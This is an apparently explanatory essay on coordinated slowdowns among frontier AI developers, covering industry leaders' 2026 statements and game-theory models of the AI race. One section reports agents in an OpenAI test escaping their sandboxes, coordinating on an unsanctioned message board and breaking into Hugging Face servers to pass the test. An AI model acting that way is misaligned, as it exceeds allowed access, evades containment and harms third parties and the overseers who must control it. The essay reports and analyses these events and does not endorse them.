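# Coordinated restraint among AI developers, and the political will to require it

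## What would it mean for AI developers to slow down together?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models. Their models run chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude and, increasingly, agents, which are programs that work through long tasks on a computer without constant supervision. Coordinated restraint is an arrangement in which competing developers limit the speed or reach of their AI development on the condition that the others do too. Within two days in September 2026, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI and a co-founder of Google DeepMind all publicly supported going more slowly. Infobae's *Los cuatro jefes de la IA ya coinciden en frenar* (2026) pointed out that each proposed something different.

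The word "slow" is part of the trouble because it can apply to several activities and leaves open who slows down and who, if anyone, makes them.

### The developers and the distance between them

The four American companies are OpenAI (which makes the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini) and xAI (Grok). Opinions differ on how many of them are at the front. In September 2026, the commentator Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thought OpenAI and Anthropic had moved ahead and the others would struggle to catch up. In November, Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, still counted three American champions.

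Leads within this group have been short. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many test results into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In spring 2025 Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the record with 144.6 points, and OpenAI's o3 took it back sixteen days later with 147.1. The top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so o3's 2.5-point lead equaled roughly two months of progress, and the two models' margins of error overlapped. A company with a two-month lead could well lose it by stopping work for three months.

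China has technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu. Since 2023, every top-ranked model on the index has been American, and Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models have lagged by seven months on average, with a low of four and a high of fourteen. Later estimates are close to that average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* (December 2026) gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, allows for up to nine.

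China's state-owned press prefers to measure the gap by performance. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a difference of about 3 percent, the smallest on record. This need not contradict a gap measured in months, because on an index where strong models score around 150, a difference of a few percent can take months to close.

Open-weight models complicate a joint slowdown because their developers publish the trained parameters, which anyone with enough computing power can then run or modify. Most of the leading Chinese companies release their best models this way. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 index points, according to Epoch AI. These two figures don't quite match, since 8 points is nearly seven months of progress at 14 points a year. Records arrive in jumps, so any such estimate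 could be off by a few months in either direction. The estimates are still good enough for a rough comparison. American rivals are weeks or a few months apart, and the best Chinese and open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly half a year or less.

### What a slowdown would slow

Training is the stage at which a company uses data and computing power to produce a model. A limit on training could cap the computing power or delay the start of a run. After training, the company's staff start using the model and running automated tests on it, often well before the public has access and sometimes with fewer safeguards. The company may release the model to the public later, or not at all. Throughout these stages, the company also does AI-assisted research, in which existing models write the code and run the experiments used to develop their successors.

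A limit on one of these activities can leave the others unaffected. If a law made companies wait six months before selling each finished model, they would already be using that model internally to develop the next one. ChinaTalk's analysis distinguishes such release delays from limits on computing power or on AI-run research, and says of the delays that "this isn't pacing", since capabilities would grow as fast as before. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has in effect argued for delaying only releases. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported him as saying that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public.

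Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has moved the other way. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he called for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block the release of dangerous models, modeled on aviation safety. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he was calling for legislation that would also set speed limits on AI-driven AI development. The main change in between was in his view of how fast models had begun to improve one another.

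### AI that builds the next AI

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building their more capable successors. Amodei described an early form of it at Davos in January 2026. He said Anthropic trains models that are good at coding and AI research, then uses them to produce the next generation and "speed up the loop". According to Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026), he added that its engineers now let Claude write code, which they then edit, and that a model might do all of a software engineer's job within six to twelve months. This falls short of the full loop because people still choose the goals.

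This makes speed itself a worry, because safety reviews may not get faster as development does. In a hypothetical case, a new generation of models takes twelve months to develop, and each generation cuts the time for the next by a quarter. The intervals are then twelve months, nine, a little under seven, about five and less than four. A safety review that takes people four months fills a third of the first interval and most of the fourth. It no longer fits in the fifth, though nobody has become more careless. The developer then has to speed up the review, skip part of it or delay the next model. AI may also speed up the review, which would ease the pressure, but the reviewers would then depend on the kind of system they are supposed to be checking.

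It is less certain whether the real intervals are shrinking like this. In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was playing a growing part in building AI. Epoch AI's index, however, has risen in a straight line since late 2024. Both could be right, because an effect only a few months old would barely show in a two-year trend, and outsiders cannot score models that companies keep to themselves. But for now, the claim of a recent acceleration rests largely on statements by people inside the companies.

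### The July break-in and the September essay

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws. The models were running as agents inside sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers meant to keep a program off the internet, but the agents escaped. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that some 1,200 of them communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that agents looking for ways to pass the test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code, data and AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model that the company never meant to release, and concedes that one of its teams had noticed message-board use and forbidden internet access in late May. OpenAI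 linked the break-in to its agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed it. The outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, looked only at 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had asked them to examine, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI called the episode a "warning shot". It complicates the argument about restraint because a rule about public release would not have covered the internal model behind most of the activity.

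Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, gave recursive self-improvement and the break-in as his two reasons for slowing down. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same disposition could take over much of the internet. His plan has three steps. The first, "embedded evaluators", is for each company to give outside safety assessors standing access much like an employee's, which Anthropic immediately committed to do. The second, "democratic coordination", would have companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law prevents such agreements. The third, "global coordination", would extend the effort to authoritarian states, above all China, as far as compliance can be verified. Hindustan Times' *Sam Altman, Elon Musk back Anthropic CEO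 Dario Amodei's warning* reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of its parent company Alphabet, said that the direction was correct but the details needed work, in a reply that The Tribune's *Direction is correct* prints in full.

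These replies commit Altman, Musk and Hassabis to very little. Altman agreed only to let evaluators into his company. Musk did not say what Amodei was right about, but reposted a July interview in which he had suggested that competitors review one another's models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*). Hassabis did not offer to let evaluators into his own company. He pointed to his July plan for an American standards body, funded by the industry and supervised by the federal government, which would examine frontier models for up to 30 days before launch. Infobae notes that this body could also coordinate a slowdown among developers if one proved necessary. His proposal goes further than anything Altman or Musk endorsed, but the body it depends on did not yet exist.

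### Pacing, pausing and banning

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean slowing the gains in capability so that safety work can keep up, while training and technical progress continue. He said explicitly that he was not asking anyone to stop. A pause halts training, deployment or release for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. A ban prohibits some kind of system altogether. On a graph of Epoch AI's index, pacing would make the line less steep, a pause would flatten it for a while, and a ban would cap it.

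Senator Bernie Sanders responded to the essay by calling for both of the stronger measures, a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. He defines superintelligence as AI that is smarter than any human and can operate beyond human control. He wrote that slowing down was not enough. Amodei's November essay calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that it would risk letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would deprive people of the technology's benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely.

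Pacing is the easiest of the three for a company to accept, and also the easiest to claim without doing. A company that paces keeps training and releasing models, only later than it would have otherwise, and outsiders never see its original schedule. A pause is easier to check because it at least has a date on which something stopped.

Amodei writes that the 2023 proposals to pause or slow down, the best known of which was the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, "made little sense back then" because nobody could say what to do with the time. Models at the time could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks, so studying them for such dangers was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He now thinks that spending an extra year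 or two on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what their developers intend) before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

For technical research, at least, this is a reasonable answer to what the time is for. But if slowing down is worthwhile only once models are capable enough to misbehave seriously, there is no case for restraint until the danger is already present. The answer also overlooks work that doesn't require a dangerous model to study, such as drafting laws, setting up inspections or negotiating with other governments. Amodei himself now includes public deliberation among the things more time would allow.

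### Alone, by agreement or by law

A company can hold back alone, as OpenAI did when it delayed some of its training runs after the break-in. It needs nobody's permission, but it alone loses out if its rivals carry on. Companies can also agree on common limits, which shares the burden but requires some way to trust one another. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* observed that nobody knew whether antitrust enforcers, who police agreements between competitors, would allow this. A law binds companies whether or not they agree to it, but it is slow to pass, which is why Amodei wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports.

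One route can lead to another. Hassabis's standards body would start as a voluntary scheme and later become a condition for selling a frontier model in the United States. Embedded evaluators started as one company's promise, and Amodei's November outline would write them into legislation.

Critics doubt that voluntary measures would achieve much without binding ones. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them, and that evaluators invited in by a company will end up either outmatched or seeking jobs at the company. He also remarks that Anthropic was ahead in the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed rules for everyone. Rishi Sunak, the former British prime minister, who advises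 Anthropic, also thinks the speed of frontier research is "too important to be left to the labs". Many lab employees seem to agree. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

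## Why does a company that fears the race keep racing?

A company at the frontier may reason that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. Fudenberg and Koh, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), count this among the obstacles to pacing. A company can reason this way even if it sincerely fears where the race leads, as a small example with invented payoffs shows.

### Two firms, two choices

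Suppose two firms each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each earns 3. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns 0, because customers move to the better model. If both race, they spend heavily just to stay level and earn 1 each.

| One firm's payoff | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 3 | 0 |
| It races | 5 | 1 |

If its rival paces, a firm gets 5 by racing and 3 by pacing; if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing is better either way, so both firms race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pacing. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, though both would gain if both cooperated. Explaining the problem to the firms doesn't help, because they already understand the payoffs. An enforceable contract would help, which is why *The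 Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) lists difficulty of enforcement among the conditions for such a failure to last.

Now suppose that racing is dangerous. If anyone races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves each firm with −15 instead of its normal payoff, whether or not it raced. A lone racer then expects 5(1 − p) − 15p, or 5 − 20p, while each firm still gets 3 if both pace. These payoffs are equal at p = 0.10. At higher probabilities, a firm that expects its rival to pace does best by pacing too. The prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each party prefers to cooperate if it is confident that the other will.

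Fear has removed the temptation to cheat, but the race can go on. If the rival is racing anyway, the catastrophe has probability p whatever the firm does. Racing then brings 1 − 16p and pacing brings −15p. Racing is ahead by 1 − p, which is positive unless catastrophe is certain. At p = 0.2 the payoffs look like this:

| One firm's payoff at p = 0.2 | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| It paces | 3 | −3 |
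| It races | 1 | −2.2 |

Both firms would much rather pace together (top left) than race each other (bottom right). But neither can bring that about alone, because a firm that stops racing while its rival continues drops from −2.2 to −3. A Nash equilibrium is an outcome in which no player can do better by changing only its own choice. This game has two, one in which both firms pace and one in which both race.

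Which one they reach depends on how much they trust each other. At p = 0.2, pacing is the better choice for a firm that sees at least a 29 percent chance that its rival will pace. At p = 0.12, that threshold rises to 69 percent. Shared fear helps by lowering the amount of trust required, but some trust is still necessary.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, gets a bleaker result from a model in which competitors decide when to deploy a very powerful AI. A catastrophe would harm everyone, so the harm cancels out of each competitor's decision to go first or wait. A worse catastrophe only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", in which competitors rationally deploy although they expect to lose by it. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game once the harm from misaligned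 AI exceeds the gain from being first. Abraham, Kavner and Moon consider competitors choosing before a race begins, whereas Tan assumes that the race is already on and that whoever comes second gets practically nothing.

The answer depends largely on whether a second racer adds danger of its own, which it didn't in the example. If each racing firm brings a separate probability p of catastrophe, joining a race raises the joining firm's own risk, and above p = 1/16, or about 6 percent, the best reply to a racing rival is to pace. Above 10 percent, pacing is best whatever the rival does, so fear alone would stop the race. Real companies probably fall between these two cases. Each trains its own models, which can fail in their own way, but a company may also believe that its rival would cause any catastrophe anyway. States can face the same problem. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) includes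 a case in which two countries both prefer a mutual pause but fear that the other would exploit it.

### How many teams, how hostile, how well informed

Safety is usually a matter of degree, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much of it teams choose to give up in a race. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

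A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Another parameter, µ, sets how much skill matters. When µ is large, skill mostly decides the race, but when it is small, a team can win by skimping on safety.

Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases its AI is now a little more dangerous. Teams stop cutting safety when se/µ equals 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. The probability of disaster is 1 − s.

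For example, with µ = 2 and full enmity, two teams take every precaution and the risk is zero, but five teams run a 60 percent risk. Each of the five is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI unsafe. Halving the enmity among the five lowers the risk to 20 percent, because each team minds losing to a rival less.

Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two hostile teams that ran no risk each learn their own capability, the risk rises to 33 percent, because a team that finds out it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions. If each also learns the other's capability, the risk rises to 42 percent. The stronger team can then guarantee a win by moving fast enough that the other has no reason to challenge it. Its safety level is its lead divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes few precautions.

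There are exceptions. When skill matters little and enmity between teams is low, teams that know one another's capabilities may be safer than teams that know only their own. And when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

Today's developers resemble the dangerous case in that their leads are short and anyone can look up their test scores. But the race model has a single finish line, whereas real companies repeatedly overtake one another and keep selling AI systems after they lose the lead. In the model, precautions only slow a company down, although in practice a safer product may sell better. The model is therefore more believable about the direction of these effects than about their size.

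### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, start from a payoff table like the one above. All three worked at OpenAI at the time. In their model, a firm cooperates if it expects a higher payoff from cooperating than from defecting, given how likely it thinks its rival is to cooperate.

From this they derive five factors that favor cooperation. One is trust that the other firm will cooperate. The other four correspond to the numbers in the table. Cooperation becomes more likely if firms gain more from pacing together (the 3), lose less from pacing alone (the 0), or gain less from racing alone (the 5), or if racing together is worse for everyone (the 1).

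In the example with p = 0.2, the risk of catastrophe cuts the lone racer's payoff from 5 to 1 and the payoff from mutual racing from 1 to −2.2. Both changes favor pacing. But the risk also cuts the lone pacer's payoff from 0 to −3, because holding back does not protect a company from its rival's accident. A sense of danger therefore does less to encourage pacing than it might seem to, unless something also protects the company that holds back first.

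Askell and colleagues expect a close race to make cooperation harder, since a company that is level with its rivals has more to gain by refusing to cooperate. They also caution that being first may be worth less than companies suppose, because late entrants can learn from the leader's research and often do better. If that holds in AI, the 5 in the table is too high, and companies would lose less by slowing down than they fear.

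### Putting numbers on the prize and the hazard

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) distinguishes two reasons for racing. Companies want the commercial prize for leading, and each ignores part of the danger that its own speed creates for the others.

Gan's model has three labs, each dividing its computing power among customers, safety research and research that makes AI more capable. It covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half the computing power on capability research and 5 percent on safety, the transition takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

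In this model, safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later stage less dangerous, so a slower lab reaches each stage better prepared. But it also spends longer at each stage, exposed to whatever the AI systems at that stage might do. A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys what all three have at stake. Only one lab can win the prize, and a year's head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5.

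Gan then calculates how much a month's delay must reduce the danger before a lab will accept it. He measures the danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly risks. If one rule bound all three labs, they would jointly accept the delay for a 0.25 percent reduction, which just offsets waiting longer for their money. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard, so it would require 0.75 percent even if speed had no effect on who wins the prize. Competition for the prize adds another 7.5 percentage points, so a racing lab requires about 8.3 percent, 33 times what the labs would accept together.

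The resulting probabilities of catastrophe depend on how much computing power every lab must devote to safety:

| | 5% on safety | 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Labs decide alone, but speed no longer affects the prize | 11.8% | 8.2% |
| One rule limits research at all labs | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Requiring more safety work helps, but the labs respond by racing harder. When the required safety share is 25 percent, they put all the remaining 75 percent into capability research, up from 50 percent. The model exaggerates this response because it leaves out revenue from customers, whom a real company could hardly stop serving. Restraint by a single lab achieves little. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the others cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk is still 57 percent.

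These percentages are outputs of a calibrated model, not forecasts. Gan assumed the 75 percent danger and the 50 percent research share, then set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would spend exactly that share. The contest therefore accounts for whatever the other forces don't explain. Its measured importance also depends on the order in which he removes the two forces. Removing the contest first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. If he first makes each lab count all the danger it causes, removing the contest closes only 39 percent. With an assumed danger of 25 percent instead of 75, the average of the two results falls from 65 to 44 percent, and the contest is no longer the larger cause.

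The case for slowing down depends mainly on the assumption that AI becomes safer with time. If safety knowledge did not accumulate, delay would only prolong exposure to the risk. The labs would not slow down, and a common rule would not require them to.

Reducing the risk to 4.1 percent also requires far more restraint than the industry's leaders have called for. Even with the usual 5 percent spent on safety, the common rule leaves just 0.06 percent of computing power for capability research and delays the end point from 18 months to 69. If the rule is allowed to delay the end point by at most a year, the risk falls only to 47 percent. That figure is closer to what Amodei has in mind, since he has spoken of an extra year or two.

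Gan broadly agrees with Armstrong and colleagues that risk rises with the number of competitors. In Gan's model, the risk is 53 percent with two racing labs, 75 percent with three, and 81 percent with four or five. Their results on openness seem to differ because they model different kinds of openness. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team can see how close its rivals are but still has a lead to defend. Gan finds that labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings at once, because none would then have a lead. Gan acknowledges that real releases come late and incomplete, and that they also reach foreign rivals.

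### Perhaps the companies simply disagree

All of this assumes that companies would rather pace together than race together. A company that thinks the danger is small may not. If it puts p close to zero and values mutual racing at 4, because faster progress brings bigger markets sooner, it prefers racing together to pacing together. Such a company disagrees with the others about what AI will do, so it isn't caught in a dilemma, and no inspector or promise from a rival would make it slow down.

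This objection is right about the optimist, but the optimist can still push everyone else to race. A rival that puts p at 0.2 knows the optimist will race regardless, so its own best reply is to race too. Askell and colleagues describe the same effect, in which less cautious companies see little harm in failing to return a favor, and cautious companies expect this and trust them less.

A low estimate of danger doesn't always remove the dilemma either. At p = 0.02 in the original example, racing together brings 0.68 and pacing together brings 3. But nearly all of that gain comes from sparing the firms an expensive contest, not from safety. A price war is also a dilemma of this kind, as Askell and colleagues point out, and customers benefit from it. If AI were that safe, the public might be glad that the companies couldn't agree to slow down.

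In Gan's model, the dilemma also weakens as the danger shrinks. If the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 percent, impatience and the share of the hazard that labs don't count are enough to make them race as fast as he assumes, even without a prize. At 5 percent, a month's delay would still cut the hazard by 0.31 percent, slightly more than the 0.25 percent that the labs would jointly require, so they would gain a little by slowing together.

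It is hard to know what the companies' leaders believe. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed a 2023 statement, which Tan quotes, saying that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". They gave up little by signing it, and it committed them to no particular estimate of the risk.

Outside estimates of the risk vary widely. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts about the next five years. On average, they gave competitive dynamics in AI a 16.6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The same study cites forecasters who put human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent, while Gan mentions surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. These figures answer different questions, so none can simply replace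 p. Still, they fall on both sides of the 10 percent threshold at which the two-firm game becomes a different kind of game, so well-informed companies could honestly disagree about which one they are playing.

However, an experiment suggests that opinions about danger only partly explain why companies keep racing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of people choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe move took a player 1.5 steps forward instead of one and paid more immediately, but it raised the player's risk of a setback after winning or tying. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

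Players chose the unsafe move no less often at 90 percent than at 60, and their attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the rival's last move, as players tended to choose the unsafe move after their rival had done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, though the evidence for this is weaker. The researchers found these patterns in an exploratory analysis after their planned hypotheses had failed. More importantly, each player risked a setback only to themselves, so the experiment cannot show how people behave when one player's mistake ruins both.

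*Against racing to AGI* (2025) questions whether racing is in a developer's own interest, since it may provoke opponents to race and leave everyone less time for caution. In the two-firm example, neither firm would keep the payoff of 5 for long, because its rival would soon race too.

The dilemma therefore explains the conduct of companies that fear the race better than that of optimistic ones. A worried company might slow down if it were confident that its rivals would too, and companies that deal with each other repeatedly can build some of that confidence by making their own restraint conditional on the others'. To slow down, an optimistic company would need new evidence of danger, or a law, rather than assurance about its rivals.

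## Could self-interested companies slow down without a government?

At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) starts from this exchange. A promise that no court will enforce can still hold if a company would lose more than it gained by breaking it, and companies that face each other repeatedly may be able to arrange that.

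### When the choice comes round again

Suppose the two firms from the original example choose between racing and pacing every few months, with no fixed end, and each can see what the other did last time. Both follow a rule that game theorists call a grim trigger: pace until the other races, then race forever.

A firm that races while the other paces earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. Both firms then race in every later period, so it earns 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2 each time. Let δ be the weight the firm puts on the next period, so that at δ = 0.5 a dollar next period is worth fifty cents now. The later losses add up to 2δ + 2δ² + 2δ³ + …, or 2δ/(1 − δ), which equals the gain of 2 when δ = 0.5. If δ is at least 0.5, the threat of returning to a race is enough to keep both firms pacing.

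If cheating goes unseen for two periods, the cheater collects the extra 2 twice before the punishment starts. Its gain is 2 + 2δ and its later losses are 2δ²/(1 − δ). These are equal when δ² = 0.5, so the required weight δ is about 0.71. If cheating goes unseen for four periods, the required weight is 0.84.

Ordinary patience would be enough to meet these thresholds, since a company that discounts the future at 10 percent a year puts a weight of about 0.98 on the next quarter. But the weight must also reflect the chance that the contest will still be undecided by then. If a company thinks there is an even chance that this quarter's choices are the last that matter, its weight drops to about 0.49 and it breaks the truce.

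The threat to compete harder is useless against a company that wins the race before anyone notices it has cheated. Suppose one period of secret racing has probability w of producing a permanent lead, after which the cheater earns 5 forever. Pacing then requires δ(1 − w) to be at least 0.5. At w = 0.3 the required weight is again about 0.71, and if w is one half or more, no amount of patience is enough. So far the leading American companies have kept overtaking one another, which suggests a low w. But a company that expects recursive self-improvement to make the next lead permanent would estimate a much higher w.

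Under a grim trigger, one misread signal also ends the truce for good. The firms could instead punish cheating with two periods of racing and then return to pacing, but this milder threat requires a weight of about 0.62. Repetition makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it, because racing is still each firm's best reply if it expects the other to race in every period.

### A race against a moving safety line

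In the repeated game, every period is the same, but in reality AI capabilities accumulate and safety research advances. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* models both. Two firms each choose a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any moment. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress. A safety threshold represents the capability that alignment research and institutions can currently handle, and it rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than racing.

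There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster that ends both firms' profits can strike at any time, and the hazard (the rate at which disaster strikes) can grow with the firm's distance above the threshold. After a pause begins, the risk lasts until safety catches up, because the more capable firm's existing AI is still above the threshold.

Each firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate β with its rival's. In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races. The leader races to a chosen distance (possibly zero) above the threshold and stops there until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level, they race if they are below the threshold, advance at speed g if on it, and pause if moderately above it.

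In this model, the leader lets its rival catch up because the rival will then hold back too, for the same reason as the leader. Only the most advanced AI creates risk, so a racing follower endangers nobody until it draws level. Letting it catch up would be less attractive if a careless follower were dangerous even while behind, as in Gan's model, where every lab adds to the risk.

Whether pacing holds depends on the effective hazard, a single number that summarizes how much danger the firms would face if they raced from the threshold. There are two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, they are 0.5 and 1:

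| Effective hazard | Can the firms pace forever from the threshold? | Is always racing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | No | Yes |
| 0.5 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Above 1 | Yes | No |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth that each firm gets when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than that, both firms prefer racing together to pacing together, so they have no reason to cooperate. The danger to everyone else could still be large, because the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* acknowledges that they would pace more readily if they also counted the harm to society.

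The upper cutoff is the growth that a firm gives up if it slows down while its rival keeps racing. Between the two cutoffs, whether a firm slows down depends on what it expects its rival to do. In an example with an effective hazard of 0.9, the leader is on the threshold at a capability of 0.20 and its rival is at 0.10. If the rival will pace once it catches up, the leader's slowdown leads to permanent safety. If the rival will race regardless, the leader gives up its lead for only a short safe interval. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 to the leader per unit of current profit, compared with 0.3448 for racing at once, so the leader races even though the difference is only 1.5 percent.

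Faster safety progress favors pacing because firms give up less growth by keeping to the threshold. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2. More patient firms are also more likely to pace. But when risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing always remains an equilibrium for some range of hazards, however close safety progress comes to full speed.

In the model, two firms can therefore end up always racing for several reasons. At low hazard, if they also discount the future heavily enough and start level on the threshold, no threat or promise can keep them from always racing. At intermediate hazard, each firm's suspicion that the other will race is enough to make both race. Firms may also race because they waited too long to slow down. When capability is far above the threshold, waiting for safety to catch up would mean losing growth for a long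 time while the danger remained, so even firms that follow the pacing strategy keep going.

This last case is hard to reconcile with Amodei's view that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense, because restraint in the model works best before the gap opens. But the model also assumes that the threshold rises at the same speed, g, whatever AI exists. If Amodei is right that safety researchers could learn little from the weak models of 2023, then g was low then and is higher now, and waiting had a purpose, even though it also let the gap grow.

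Secrecy weakens pacing here much as it does in the repeated game. Suppose a rival sees a new model only after a lag L, when the company deploys it. A cheater can race unseen for that long and build a lead of L(1 − g), which it keeps even if the rival then races too. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag; below the lower one, it survives none; between them, it survives lags up to a maximum. With the parameters above and a constant hazard of 0.9, the formula gives a maximum lag of about 55 percent of the average time an open race would last before disaster. At a hazard of 0.6, it is only about 5 percent. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* suggests that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by tracking models before deployment.

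A harder problem is that both firms in the model know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it is rising, which nobody can measure for real AI systems. Two companies that sincerely intend to pace themselves could disagree about whether they have already crossed the threshold, and each would have a commercial reason to place it higher.

### Waiting for the other to stop

*Racing to Ruin*, published two months earlier, assumes that a firm that stops can never restart and that danger comes only from further development. If each firm learns too slowly that the other has stopped, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. If they learn fast enough, the firms always stop eventually, but each would rather stop second, since the firm that stops first falls behind until its rival notices.

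Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that a firm's rival might be a type that never stops. In the case they consider, a firm always prefers to stop if its rival does. When trust is low, both firms race until disaster. When trust is moderate, they may either stop at once or race until disaster. When trust is high, an endless race between two rational firms becomes unlikely.

When firms trust each other only moderately, better monitoring can make them less likely to stop. A firm that will quickly learn that its rival has stopped can safely wait for the rival to go first, and if both wait, neither stops. Stopping early becomes safe again only when detection is even faster, because the rival then responds almost immediately.

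### Promises that bind only if others sign

A conditional promise removes the risk of going first. Suppose each firm in the original two-firm example can sign a binding promise to pace that takes effect only if the other signs too. If the rival signs, a firm earns 3 by signing and 1 by refusing, because both keep racing unless both sign. If the rival refuses, the firm earns 1 either way. Signing therefore never leaves a firm worse off, even though the underlying game is a prisoner's dilemma. The promise must be binding because, once both have signed, either firm could earn 5 by breaking it while the other keeps it.

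A promise among four developers needs a rule for how many must sign before it takes effect. If all four must sign, no company can profit by staying out, but a single refusal keeps the promise from binding anyone, and an optimist that enjoys the race will refuse. If three are enough, the fourth can race against three companies that have slowed down. A lower threshold is easier to reach but makes refusing more profitable.

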